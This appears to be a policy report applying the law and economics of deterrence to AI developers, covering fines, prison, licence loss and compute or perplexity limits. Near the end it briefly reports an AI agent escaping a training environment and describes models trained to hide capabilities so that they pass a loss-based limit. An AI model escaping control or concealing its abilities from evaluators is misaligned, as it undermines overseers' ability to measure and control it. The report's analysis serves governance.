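Earlier intervention works better when the state knows more than the person creating the risk, or when that person could not pay for the harm. In one of Shavell's examples, someone gains $50 from an act that has a 10 percent chance of doing $1,000 of harm. A penalty imposed only after the harm cannot deter him unless he has at least $500 to lose. A $100 penalty that is certain to follow the act itself deters him even if he has only $50.

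The safeguard shows the same difference on a larger scale. Leaving it out raises the chance of disaster by 0.9 percentage points. A penalty that fell only after a disaster would have to exceed $30 billion ÷ 0.009, or about $3.3 trillion, even if the authorities could always collect it. A penalty for leaving out the safeguard need only exceed $60 billion if the authorities punish half of offenders. This advantage depends on inspection, because if the chance of punishment fell below 0.9 percent, the act-based penalty would have to be larger.

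An act-based penalty also works on a developer that does not believe its system is dangerous, because G/q does not depend on the probability of a catastrophe. The developer may still underestimate its chance of being caught, but regulators can correct that by inspecting often and publishing the results. They have no comparable way to show the developer how likely an unprecedented disaster is.

Shavell's considerations conflict for AI. Developers usually know more than officials about what their systems can do, which favours waiting until harm occurs. But the possible harm is far larger than their assets, which favours acting before it occurs. The cost of judging many cases is a weaker reason to wait than it is for road accidents, because only a few companies build the most advanced systems. Shavell observes that safety regulators, because their knowledge is limited, tend to regulate only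 what they can judge with some confidence. They require sprinklers in a hotel but normally let the owner decide how much wood to store in the basement.

### When nobody is left to punish

A harm-based penalty also requires a working legal system after the harm. If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to award damages or enforce a prison sentence. A smaller disaster could have the same effect if it destroyed the courts or the government. Replacing damages with prison does not solve this problem, though it does solve the problem of a company that cannot pay.

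Hylton mentions an old puzzle about punishment on the last day on earth. Someone who punishes only to deter has no reason to punish then, because there will be no later crimes. Immanuel Kant disagreed with that approach, arguing that if the people of an island agreed to dissolve their society and scatter, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison because he deserved it. After human extinction, nobody would be left to punish or be punished, so anyone who wants to punish a developer for creating that risk, whether to deter others or because the developer deserves it, has to do so beforehand.

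Many catastrophes would leave courts working, so an executive might go to prison even if the company could not pay the damages. But the threat is weak if the disaster is unlikely. A 20-year sentence for a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening amounts to an expected 73 days in prison, or about 36 days if only half of such disasters left a working court.

Weil's proposal to award punitive damages after near misses avoids part of the problem, because courts would impose them after a smaller accident. But it deters developers only to the extent that they expect a smaller accident to come before a catastrophe. If the first serious failure could be the catastrophe, the penalty has to apply to the dangerous act itself.

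The authorities must then punish the act before any disaster happens, but this is a minor constraint. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the courts have a 99 percent chance of having time to act. Even if every disaster ended the prosecution, the chance of punishment would fall only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent, and the necessary fine would rise from $60 billion to about $60.6 billion.

### What if the gain has no ceiling?

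So far the gain from leaving out the safeguard has been the $30 billion it costs. A developer in a race may gain much more from saving time. Suppose installing the safeguard takes six months, and the developer believes a six-month lead is worth $2 trillion. With a 50 percent chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed about $4 trillion to deter the developer. It could not pay that even if it won the race, because it would then have about $3 trillion.

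Polinsky and Shavell's warning about underestimated gains is especially serious here, because officials can look up the price of a safeguard but can only guess what a company expects to gain from winning. Some founders may also want things money does not measure, such as fame or power. Cooter accepts that courts have no rule for calculating the right punishment for a malicious act, because they cannot measure the satisfaction the offender gets from it. An ambition to build the first superhuman AI would be about as hard to measure.

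A law that binds every competitor reduces the gain from skipping a safeguard, because a developer that stops to install it loses no ground to rivals that have to stop for just as long. But a developer can still get ahead by cheating, and the temptation to do so may grow when everyone else is obeying. The law also does little about rivals in countries that have no such law.

Another response is to take away the gain. If inspectors find the missing safeguard before release and can order the company to withhold the system, the company loses the benefit of its head start, whether that is worth $2 billion or $2 trillion. A penalty is still needed as well if some violations go undetected. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed the gain from an undetected violation. As the chance of detection approaches 100 percent, the order alone becomes almost enough.

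Neither response works on a developer that expects success to put it beyond the reach of the law. Its value of q is close to zero, so no penalty of any kind is large enough to deter it. Shavell's general advice is to prevent acts directly when sanctions are ineffective. For such a developer, stopping the project would be the only reliable way to prevent the harm.

### Punishing a risk that harmed nobody

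Suppose two developers leave out the same safeguard, but only one of their systems causes a disaster. An act-based law punishes both developers equally. People who think punishment should depend on results will find this unfair to the developer whose system did no harm. Existing law partly reflects this view, since it punishes murder more severely than attempted murder.

Act-based penalties also punish more people. In the simplest model in Garoupa and Obidzinski's *The Scope of Punishment*, they do so even though act-based and harm-based penalties deter equally well. If 100 companies each ran a 1 percent risk of causing harm, a harm-based law would punish one of them on average. An act-based law that caught half of them would punish 50, of which 49 or 50 would probably have harmed nobody.

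The usual defence of punishing a developer even when no harm follows is that it controls whether it installs the safeguard, but not whether a 1 percent chance of harm comes true. The law already applies this reasoning when it fines a hotel without sprinklers or convicts a drunk driver who gets home safely. The argument is easier to accept for a fine than for a long prison term. Even someone who cares mainly about results may agree that a company should not keep the $30 billion it saved by breaking the law.

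That argument supports taking back only $30 billion, but the fine in the example has to exceed $60 billion. The extra $30 billion is necessary only because other offenders escape, and a company that is caught can reasonably complain about paying for them. Better detection would resolve much of this complaint. If inspectors caught 90 percent of offenders, the fine would need to be only slightly more than $33 billion.

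Someone also has to bring the case. *Retributive Damages*, a law review article, discusses whether damages meant as punishment should reach "harmless" misconduct and, if so, who should sue. An injured person has a reason to sue and evidence of what happened. When a developer leaves out a safeguard and nothing goes wrong, nobody is injured, and outsiders can seldom tell that the safeguard is missing. Shavell gives the same reasons for leaving most enforcement of safety rules to public inspectors.

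Lawmakers could compromise by imposing a moderate penalty for the act and a heavier one if harm follows, as the law does for attempted and completed murder. After a catastrophe, however, nobody may be able to impose the heavier penalty. The penalty for the act would then have to exceed G/q on its own.

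## Imprisonment and other punishments that are not money

A fine can take no more than the offender owns. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell 2003) gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets that could spend $10,000 to prevent $25,000 of pollution damage. The authorities trace only 5 percent of such pollution to its source. Even a fine of all its assets would therefore cost the firm only $5,000 on average, half of what it saves by polluting.

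The state can respond in three ways. It can catch more polluters, since a $100,000 fine would be enough if the chance of punishment were above 10 percent. It can intervene before the pollution happens. Or it can add a punishment that does not depend on the offender's wealth, such as prison. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, lists the same three responses and argues that the limit on what offenders can pay largely explains why societies need criminal law as well as tort law. He expects lawsuits to deter most rich people, and thinks criminal law exists mainly for people who could not pay damages. An AI developer with $1 trillion is far richer than the offenders he had in mind, but it could not pay for $20 trillion of harm either.

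### When a fine is not enough

In *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, Shavell (1985) analysed when punishments other than money are worth their cost to society. He restated the analysis in 2003. An offender's wealth, his gain from the act and his chance of escaping punishment determine whether a fine can deter him. The harm he is likely to do determines whether more deterrence than a fine provides is worth the cost.

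How large a fine offenders can pay depends on their wealth. Someone who owns a few hundred dollars has little to lose from a fine, while a developer with $1 trillion could pay the $60 billion fine needed to enforce the safeguard when inspectors catch half of offenders. A start-up with $1 billion that saves $200 million by skipping a safeguard can pay the $400 million fine needed at that detection rate, but not the $2 billion fine needed if inspectors catch only a tenth of offenders.

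The chance of escaping punishment is a more serious problem with the largest developers, since no fine they could pay is large enough if the chance of punishment is only 2 percent. The few employees who know that a safeguard is missing may own shares in the company, which would give them a reason to keep quiet.

A developer that skips a safeguard may gain a lead over rivals worth far more than the safeguard would have cost. The fine needed to deter this can then exceed the developer's assets, even if violations are likely to be detected.

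**The expected harm.** The more harm an act is likely to do, the more society should be willing to spend on preventing it. The missing safeguard adds $180 billion of expected harm, so this condition is easily met. Posner, however, considers exposing many people to a small chance of death less serious than a violent attack, even when this is almost certain to kill someone, because people accept small risks for modest sums. On his view, a one-in-a-million risk to everyone on earth would justify much less punishment than a one-in-a-hundred risk.

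Shavell also concludes that the state should normally fine offenders as much as they can pay before it uses prison. In his example, a man who owns $30,000 faces a $20,000 fine and two years in prison. A $30,000 fine and one year might deter him just as well, and the state would save the cost of a year's imprisonment. An exception is that a day or two in jail may deter a fairly wealthy person as well as a $10,000 fine would, and may cost the state less than collecting the money. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, find that the best fine is higher for rich offenders than for poor ones.

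Applied to the largest AI developers, Shavell's rule leaves prison for cases where detection is poor or the gain is very large.

### The company and the people who run it

This report has so far treated the company as a single person, but the people who decide to leave out a safeguard are not the people who pay the company's fines. Suppose a product manager will receive a $5 million bonus if a new model is ready by June, and the safeguard would delay it until December. A $60 billion fine would fall almost entirely on the shareholders. The board therefore has good reason to insist on the safeguard, but the manager could earn the bonus by falsely telling the board that it is already in place.

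The board can dismiss the manager and may be able to recover his bonus, but he could never repay the $60 billion. If he has a 10 percent chance of being caught, a personal fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter him, which is probably more than he owns. Shavell's conditions for prison can therefore apply to a manager even when they do not apply to his company.

The reasons for imprisoning a manager may not apply to the company's founder. If she owns a tenth of a $1 trillion company, her share of the $30 billion saving is $3 billion. With a 10 percent chance of punishment, a personal fine above $30 billion would deter her, and she could pay it from her $100 billion stake. A state that followed Shavell's rule strictly would fine the founder and imprison the manager. Many people would think this unjust, which is a reason to make both liable to imprisonment even if fining the founder would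 be cheaper.

Another weakness of fines on individuals is that a company may indemnify its managers, promising to pay their legal costs, damages or fines. If it pays the product manager's $50 million fine, he loses nothing, and the company still keeps most of what it saved. Lawmakers can forbid such payments for deliberate offences. Insurers already refuse to cover most deliberate wrongdoing because, as Posner explains, people with cover would be more likely to do it. But a company can get around a ban by repaying the manager through a bonus the following year and calling it a reward for something else.

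Nobody can serve another person's prison sentence, but the company could still pay the manager in advance for running the risk. If he would accept $10 million for each year in prison, he would accept $2 million for a 10 percent chance of a two-year sentence, which is trivial for a company that saves $30 billion. So prison does not completely separate the manager's interests from the company's money.

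But such a deal is much harder to make than an ordinary indemnity. No court would enforce it, and a written version would give prosecutors strong evidence. Some managers would also refuse any payment, because no amount would make up for the disgrace or the years away from their children. For them prison is an incompensable loss, as a child's death is for the parents in Cooter's work.

The law must also threaten the right person. A company might give formal responsibility for safety to a junior employee who needs the job and has no power to delay a release. Threatening her with prison would not change the decision to release, and it might discourage careful people from taking safety jobs. The duty should fall on whoever can stop the release, and on anyone who deceives that person.

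### What prison costs

A fine moves money from the offender to the state, while prison uses up resources. The state has to build and staff the prison, society loses the prisoner's work, and the prisoner suffers. Shavell gives an example in which a prison sentence is as bad for the prisoner as losing 1,000, and its total cost to society is 1,500.

For ordinary theft, the costs of imprisonment can exceed the harm that a longer sentence prevents, but they are tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe. Imprisoning ten executives for ten years, at $100,000 a year each, would cost $10 million, compared with $180 billion of expected harm from one missing safeguard.

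Prison is still wasteful if it punishes people who behaved well. Under strict liability, a careful developer whose system did harm would pay damages to the victims. If the penalty were prison, society would bear the cost of the sentence as well as the harm, even when releasing the system had been the right decision. Shavell therefore prefers to reserve prison for people at fault. If courts never made mistakes and the threat was strong enough, nobody would go to prison, because everyone would obey.

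Courts make mistakes, and a state can refund a fine but cannot give back years spent in prison. Even a low rate of wrongful conviction can matter if most people obey the law. Suppose 95 of 100 executives install a safeguard and five do not. If courts convict half of the guilty and 2 percent of the innocent, they will imprison two or three guilty executives and about two innocent ones.

Courts can demand stronger evidence, but then more guilty people will escape. If this cut the chance of convicting a guilty executive from 50 percent to 25 percent, the sentence would have to double to keep the expected time in prison the same. Doubling a long sentence may not double its effect, because people care less about distant years. Posner calculates that for someone who discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a ten-year sentence is about 6.1 times as bad as a one-year sentence and a 20-year sentence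 only 8.5 times as bad, so the second ten years add about 40 percent to the deterrent effect of the first ten. For executives, much of the damage may come from being imprisoned at all, since even a short sentence can end a career. Both effects favour short sentences and frequent inspections over long sentences that courts rarely impose.

Posner also warns against confusing knowledge of a risk with an intention to do harm. The managers of a railway know that their trains will probably kill some people at crossings each year, but he does not think this makes them murderers. They gain nothing from the deaths, only from avoiding precautions that may cost more than they are worth to society. Likewise, an AI developer should not go to prison merely for knowing that its system carried some risk. An executive who knowingly leaves out a legally required safeguard has a weaker case against imprisonment,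 especially if the safeguard is clearly worth its cost.

### Do people treat fines as prices?

People may also prefer prison because a fine can look like a fee for permission. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind if parents came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centres never had a fine.

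The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

| Period | Centres with the fine | Centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they cannot decide between them from their data. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness until the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. Or they may have worried that the centre would do something drastic, such as expelling the child, until the fine led them to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen.

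The second explanation is at least as relevant to companies as the first. Suppose AI developers are unsure what a regulator would do about a missing safeguard, and some fear that it would shut them down. A new law that sets a fine of $10 million could then make them less careful, even if nobody's moral views changed. To avoid this, the law would have to make clear that the regulator may still impose a harsher penalty than the fine.

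Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) used the same fine at ten centres in a follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. Lateness again rose and stayed high after the fine ended. This time they tracked individual families, and those who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. This is worrying for a law meant mainly to restrain the least careful.

Other evidence is less clear. In online surveys about a similar situation, people said a fine would make them late less often, but they may act differently at the end of a working day.

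Laboratory work suggests that people respond to penalties in different ways. In an experiment reported in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), participants received money for agreeing to do a task. If they failed to do it, they kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some faced no penalty for this, some had to pay the partner a small amount, and some had to pay in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but the payments made selfish participants do more of the task and participants who cared about others do less.

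In a fourth version, the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so participants could not regard it as compensation. People who cared about others then performed better. This suggests that a fine paid to the state is less likely to look like a price than the same amount paid to the victim as damages.

The timing of a payment may matter too. In *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira 2024), participants could take money from another person. Some paid a fee beforehand and others paid an equal fine afterwards. The fee reduced the total amount taken, while the fine had no significant overall effect. So a payment that looks like a price is not always the weaker deterrent. *Are All 'Legal Dollars' Created Equal?* (Teichman and Feldman 2007) also argues that the form of a legal payment matters, and suggests that switching to pollution taxes might change how polluters treat the cost the law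 imposes on their activity.

None of these experiments involved prison, but Rizzolli and Tremewan's *Hard labor in the lab* compared a fine with an unpleasant task. In the experiment, 146 participants in Vienna could steal up to €5 from someone else. Some of those convicted had to move 96 sliders into position on a computer screen, which is very tedious. Others paid a fine equal to what they had earlier said they would pay to avoid the task. If people care only about how unpleasant a punishment is, the two should deter equally well.

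The results depended on how the experimenters assigned guilt. Under a harsh procedure, which no fair legal system could use, they punished 90 percent of thieves and 50 percent of innocent people. The task then deterred 30 percent of participants, compared with 17 percent for the fine. But participants who still stole when facing the task took more than those facing the fine, so the total amount stolen differed little. Under a lenient procedure, which punished 50 percent of thieves and 10 percent of innocent people, the task did no better than the fine.

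Evidence from day-care fines may tell us little about companies. Parents at a day-care centre know the teacher, pay the fine themselves and are certain to be caught. An AI company's finance department probably treats a fine as a cost already, so a fine cannot do much to weaken the company's moral motives. A $2.70 fine is also too small to deter a parent who needs another half hour at work, whereas a $60 billion penalty would matter to an AI company whatever it was called.

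The experiments may be more relevant to the company's employees. An engineer who thinks it is wrong to leave out a safeguard may object more strongly if doing so is a crime than if her manager can say the company has budgeted for the fine. The threat of prison might strengthen her position, but so might a clear prohibition with a large fine on the company.

### Does prison deter executives?

There is good evidence that punishment deters ordinary crime. Shavell cites increases in crime during police strikes, a fall in poisonings after scientists became better at detecting poison, and less tax evasion where audits and penalties increased. He notes that some studies find only small effects. The research is hard to interpret because prison reduces crime partly by keeping offenders off the streets, and because places with more crime may respond by passing harsher laws, which can make punishment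 look useless.

Posner reports that in most studies, making sentences 10 percent longer reduces crime by less than 10 percent. Raising the chance of conviction by the same proportion usually has a larger effect.

The evidence that punishment deters corporate crime is weaker. A 2014 systematic review by the criminologist Sally Simpson and colleagues found no consistent deterrent effect from punishment alone, and more promising results when authorities combined methods such as inspections, advice and penalties. Prison might still deter executives, but the effect is hard to measure because governments seldom imprison them, which leaves few cases to study, and because undetected offences do not appear in the data.

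Even the executives who did go to prison often received short sentences. According to Posner's article, the average federal prison sentence in the United States in 1981 was 4.1 months for antitrust offences and 161.2 months for bank robbery. We cannot infer from research on such short sentences how executives would respond to a real prospect of five years in prison.

Executives may respond more strongly to the threat of prison than most criminals do, because they usually plan their decisions, take legal advice and have well-paid careers to lose. But they can hire excellent lawyers and spread a decision across so many meetings that no one person seems responsible. A law that carried long sentences but led to almost no convictions would probably achieve little.

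### People who already risk dying

An AI catastrophe might kill the executives who caused it. If the risk of death does not make them careful, the risk of prison probably will not either.

If leaving out the safeguard raises the chance of disaster from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, an executive who expects to live another 40 years and would certainly die in the disaster loses an average of 0.36 years of life, or about 131 days. If leaving it out also carries a 50 percent chance of a five-year prison sentence, he loses an average of two and a half years of freedom. Prison is the stronger threat unless a day in prison is less than a seventh as bad to him as a day lost to an early death.

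If the executive believes that the danger is only a tenth as large, his expected loss of life falls to 13 days, but his expected time in prison is unchanged. The threat of prison is most useful for deterring people like him, who wrongly think that their system is safe.

The threat of prison gives someone a reason to install the safeguard even if he believes that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous system. He may think that he will face the same risk of death whatever he does, but he can avoid prison by obeying the law.

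The objection is stronger if detection is poor. With a 2 percent chance of conviction, a five-year sentence means an average of about 36 days in prison, which may add little to an executive's existing fears. The objection is also stronger for someone who believes the catastrophe is likely and goes ahead anyway. If leaving out the safeguard adds 9 percentage points to his chance of death, he gives up an average of 3.6 years of life. He must want success very badly, and another two and a half years in prison may not change his mind.

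Shavell notes that threatening people whom no punishment can deter only adds the cost of punishing them. In his example, an act does 100 of harm and the worst available punishment is as bad as a loss of 50. The state can deter people who gain 40 from the act, but not those who gain 70. If officials cannot tell the two groups apart, they have to threaten both or neither, and the threat is worthwhile only if enough people are in the group that gains 40. An AI company may have many ordinary managers who fear prison and a few leaders who would risk anything to build the first superhuman system. The law is worth having because it can deter the managers, and the leaders cannot build the system without them. But stopping the leaders themselves may require taking away their ability to build it.

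### Disqualification, licence loss and withdrawal

Incapacitation means preventing someone from offending again without relying on their fear of punishment. Shavell argues in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* that it can be better than deterrence because it brings benefits however small the chance of punishment. Deterrence fails if offenders think they will probably escape, but incapacitation still stops those who are caught from offending again.

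Prison incapacitates people, but the state has other methods that are often cheaper:

| Punishment | What it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Almost all of a person's outside work | The company can replace the person |
| Disqualification | Holding certain posts | The person may keep control informally |
| Loss of a licence | A company's work on regulated systems | Customers and careful employees also suffer |
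| Withdrawal of a model | Use of one system | It cannot recall copies outside the company's control |

Shavell suggests judging such punishments by how unpleasant they are for the offender relative to what they cost society. Disqualification does well on this test. An executive who earns $5 million a year and could earn only $500,000 elsewhere would lose $45 million over a ten-year ban, and the state would spend very little. Society may lose some of his talent, but it would lose all of it if he were in prison.

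Disqualification may also deter people who care little about money. A founder with $10 billion can afford to lose her salary, but she may care very much about leading the company that builds the most advanced AI, and a ban would stop her from doing so. To be effective, the ban has to cover informal control as well as job titles. Otherwise, she could resign as chief executive and keep giving orders as the largest shareholder. She might also move to a country that does not recognise the ban.

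Removing individuals achieves little if others are ready to take their place. Posner makes this point about drug dealing, where imprisoning one dealer may create an opening for another. An AI company can appoint a new chief executive within days, who will face the same rivals and investors. The replacement might be more careful after seeing what happened to his predecessor, but that would be deterrence, not incapacitation.

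Taking away a company's licence punishes the whole organisation, but it is possible only if the law requires a licence. For a company whose value comes almost entirely from advanced AI, losing the licence would be nearly as bad as a fine that took everything. As a deterrent, it has the same upper limit as a fine, because the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Its advantages over a fine are that the dangerous work stops and the state does not have to collect any money.

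A regulator will hesitate to revoke the company's licence if hospitals, banks and government offices depend on its models. Suppose inspectors detect half of violations and the regulator revokes the licence in one detected case out of ten. A company worth $1 trillion then expects to lose $50 billion by leaving out the $30 billion safeguard, so it installs the safeguard. If the regulator revokes the licence in only one detected case out of 20, the expected loss is $25 billion and the company leaves the safeguard out. A shorter suspension, or a ban on training new models while existing services continue, would do less damage to customers, so the threat might be more believable.

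Withdrawing a single model is the most precise of these measures because it removes the dangerous system and leaves the rest of the business alone. It is a weak deterrent if it comes late. If a model would earn $40 billion over its lifetime and the regulator withdraws it after it has earned $30 billion, the company loses only the last $10 billion. To deter the company, the regulator would also have to take back the earlier earnings and impose a further penalty to make up for violations that nobody detects.

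Withdrawal also works only while the company controls the model, as it does when customers reach the model through the company's own computers. It fails if the company has published the model for download, thieves have copied it, or the system has escaped human control. For these dangers the state has to act before release, and punishing the company or its managers afterward cannot undo the harm.

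All the alternatives to prison depend on inspectors finding out what the company has done, so prison has a narrower use in punishing people who deceive them. Posner notes that criminal law covers conduct that would defeat other legal rules, such as bribing officials or leaving the scene of an accident. Falsifying a safety test or hiding a missing safeguard from inspectors is similar. Prosecutors can prove such deception without proving how dangerous the system was, and an honest developer is unlikely to commit it by mistake. If the threat of prison made managers tell inspectors the truth, inspectors would be more likely to detect violations, and fines that are now too small to deter violations might be enough.

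## Deciding which AI conduct to forbid

Before inspectors can detect violations, lawmakers have to decide what AI developers must not do. The six-step argument assumes that lawmakers can decide this and that the prohibition is worth the benefits lost.

Cooter's rule is to forbid an act when the right conduct is easier to determine than the harm. Officials considering the release of a powerful AI system know neither, so they have to ask which would be easier to determine.

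To learn the expected harm, officials would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Tests can show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but not how many people will try or how often they will succeed. The right level of care is also hard to learn, as Weil pointed out. But officials can tell that one precaution is worth taking without knowing how much care is enough overall. For example, it is clear that a company should check whether a new model can help make biological weapons before releasing it to millions of people.

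The answer therefore depends on how narrowly lawmakers describe the conduct. Whether a company should release a system depends on the system's total benefits and harms, which are hard to estimate. Whether it should take a single precaution is usually easier to determine.

Lawmakers can also require developers to pay for tests that look for dangerous faults. Suppose a $50 million test has one chance in 1,000 of revealing a fault that would do $180 billion of expected harm, and the developer would then fix it. The test is worth $180 million, so requiring it makes sense even if officials have overestimated the harm threefold.

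*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tax on a measurable activity can change what companies do without requiring officials to set technical requirements or settle disputes about what counts as AI. A government could also introduce one quickly, because it already has a tax system, but officials would still have to choose the rate.

### Fixed limits and steeply rising harm

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examined a similar choice in pollution control, between a charge for each unit of pollution and a fixed limit on the total. Weitzman assumed officials are unsure what it costs companies to pollute less. A charge then fixes the cost of cutting the last unit but leaves total pollution uncertain, while a limit does the reverse.

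Suppose the factory by the river makes 100 barrels of waste a month and can treat or discharge each one. Officials think the first barrel costs $2 to treat, the second $4, and so on up to $200 for the hundredth. The fish can tolerate 50 barrels a month, but a 51st would kill the whole stock, worth $10,000. Officials can forbid the factory to discharge more than 50 barrels, or they can charge it $100 for each barrel it discharges and expect it to treat the 50 that cost $100 or less to treat.

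Each barrel costs $40 more to treat than officials think. Under the charge, the factory treats only 30 barrels, discharges 70 and kills the fish. Under the limit, it spends about $2,400 more on treatment, and the fish survive.

A charge works better if every barrel kills $100 worth of fish. The factory still discharges 70 barrels, but this is now the best outcome, because treating another 20 would cost between $102 and $140 a barrel. A limit of 50 would waste about $400 a month.

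Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a charge over a limit can be written as

σ² × (c − h) / 2c²

Here c is the increase in treatment cost from one barrel to the next, h is the increase in harm from one barrel to the next, and σ is the typical size of the officials' error about the cost. In the second case, c is $2, h is zero and σ is $40, so the charge is better by $400. If each barrel did $6 more harm than the one before, the limit would be better by $800. The formula treats both costs and harms as straight lines near the best quantity, as Bourany (2023) explains in the lecture slides *Price vs Quantity*.

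Steeply rising harm therefore favours a fixed limit, but this result depends on several assumptions, including that officials charge the same rate for every barrel. If they charged nothing for the first 50 barrels and $10,000 for the 51st, the factory would stop at 50. A price that jumps like this works much like a sanction.

Weitzman's basic formula also assumes that officials' errors about cost are unrelated to their errors about harm. For AI they may be closely related, because a system that turns out more capable than expected is probably both more profitable and more dangerous. A charge would then let companies do more of the risky activity when it is more dangerous, which strengthens the case for a limit.

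Most importantly, officials need some idea of where the harm becomes steep. Suppose they know that the fish will die somewhere between the first barrel and the hundredth, but each barrel seems equally likely to be the one that kills them. Each barrel then adds 1 percentage point to the chance of losing $10,000, an expected harm of $100, which is the same as in the second case, where the charge did better. So believing that AI becomes catastrophic beyond some unknown level of capability is not by itself a reason to prefer a fixed limit.

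When harm crosses borders, Weitzman (2019) finds in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* that each government acting in its own interest should still use the original rule to choose between a charge and a limit, based on its own costs and benefits. A country that counts only the harm to its own people may therefore choose a charge when a limit would be better for the world as a whole.

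### A limit on computing power

The easiest limit to write down is one on training compute, the number of calculations a company uses to train a model. Companies plan this number in advance, and the largest training runs need many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide from inspectors.

Training compute becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do over time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company could reach the same capability after two years with about a thirty-sixth of the compute, without breaking the rules. Officials could lower the compute limit sixfold each year to keep up, but it would then cover more and more small projects.

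Companies can also improve a model after its main training or let it reason for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger training runs, just as companies were turning to these other methods. He thought larger training runs might be reaching their limits. OpenAI's results in 2026 suggest otherwise, but his warning about the law still applies because a company barred from one approach can use the other.

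A compute limit would also stop harmless work. A very large weather-forecasting model might exceed the limit even though it could not help anyone make a weapon, while a smaller model trained on virology might stay below it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor guide to risk, but defends its use for some purposes. A mistake does little harm if a law only requires companies to register large projects with the government, but officials need to compare costs and benefits carefully if the law prevents companies from deploying models. The paper adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until government agencies can evaluate the risks themselves. Compute is therefore better suited to deciding who must report to a regulator than who has committed a crime.

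### A limit on capability: the dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the leaders of two rival AI companies publicly discussed a limit based on what models can do. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed perplexity as the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

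Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not pass until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expects new and transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know what they will be. He also expects today's main methods of checking models to work less well by then.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made on 30 November. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. They think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman also argue that the rules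 must be shared, so that careful companies do not fall behind. They say OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause hurt it competitively.

In Weitzman's terms, this proposal sets a fixed quantity. Tying the first limit to monitoring is sensible, because expected harm probably rises steeply once nobody can tell what a system is doing. But it is hard to convert that point into a score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit may still be worthwhile if it gives researchers time to find out.

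Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without a sanction, their proposed prohibition would bind only companies that chose to comply.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. First, loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as its makers want.

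A comparison of four OpenAI models shows how much this matters. The scores come from *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
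| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but the two had nearly the same pretraining scores. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Since then, pretraining has improved sharply again.

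Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the simple example of a very capable model trained never to write the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might need to read the company's code and data to find subtler ones. They could also give the model extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

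Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Models read text in pieces called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to the limit. Measuring the score per character would remove much of this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test for the companies.

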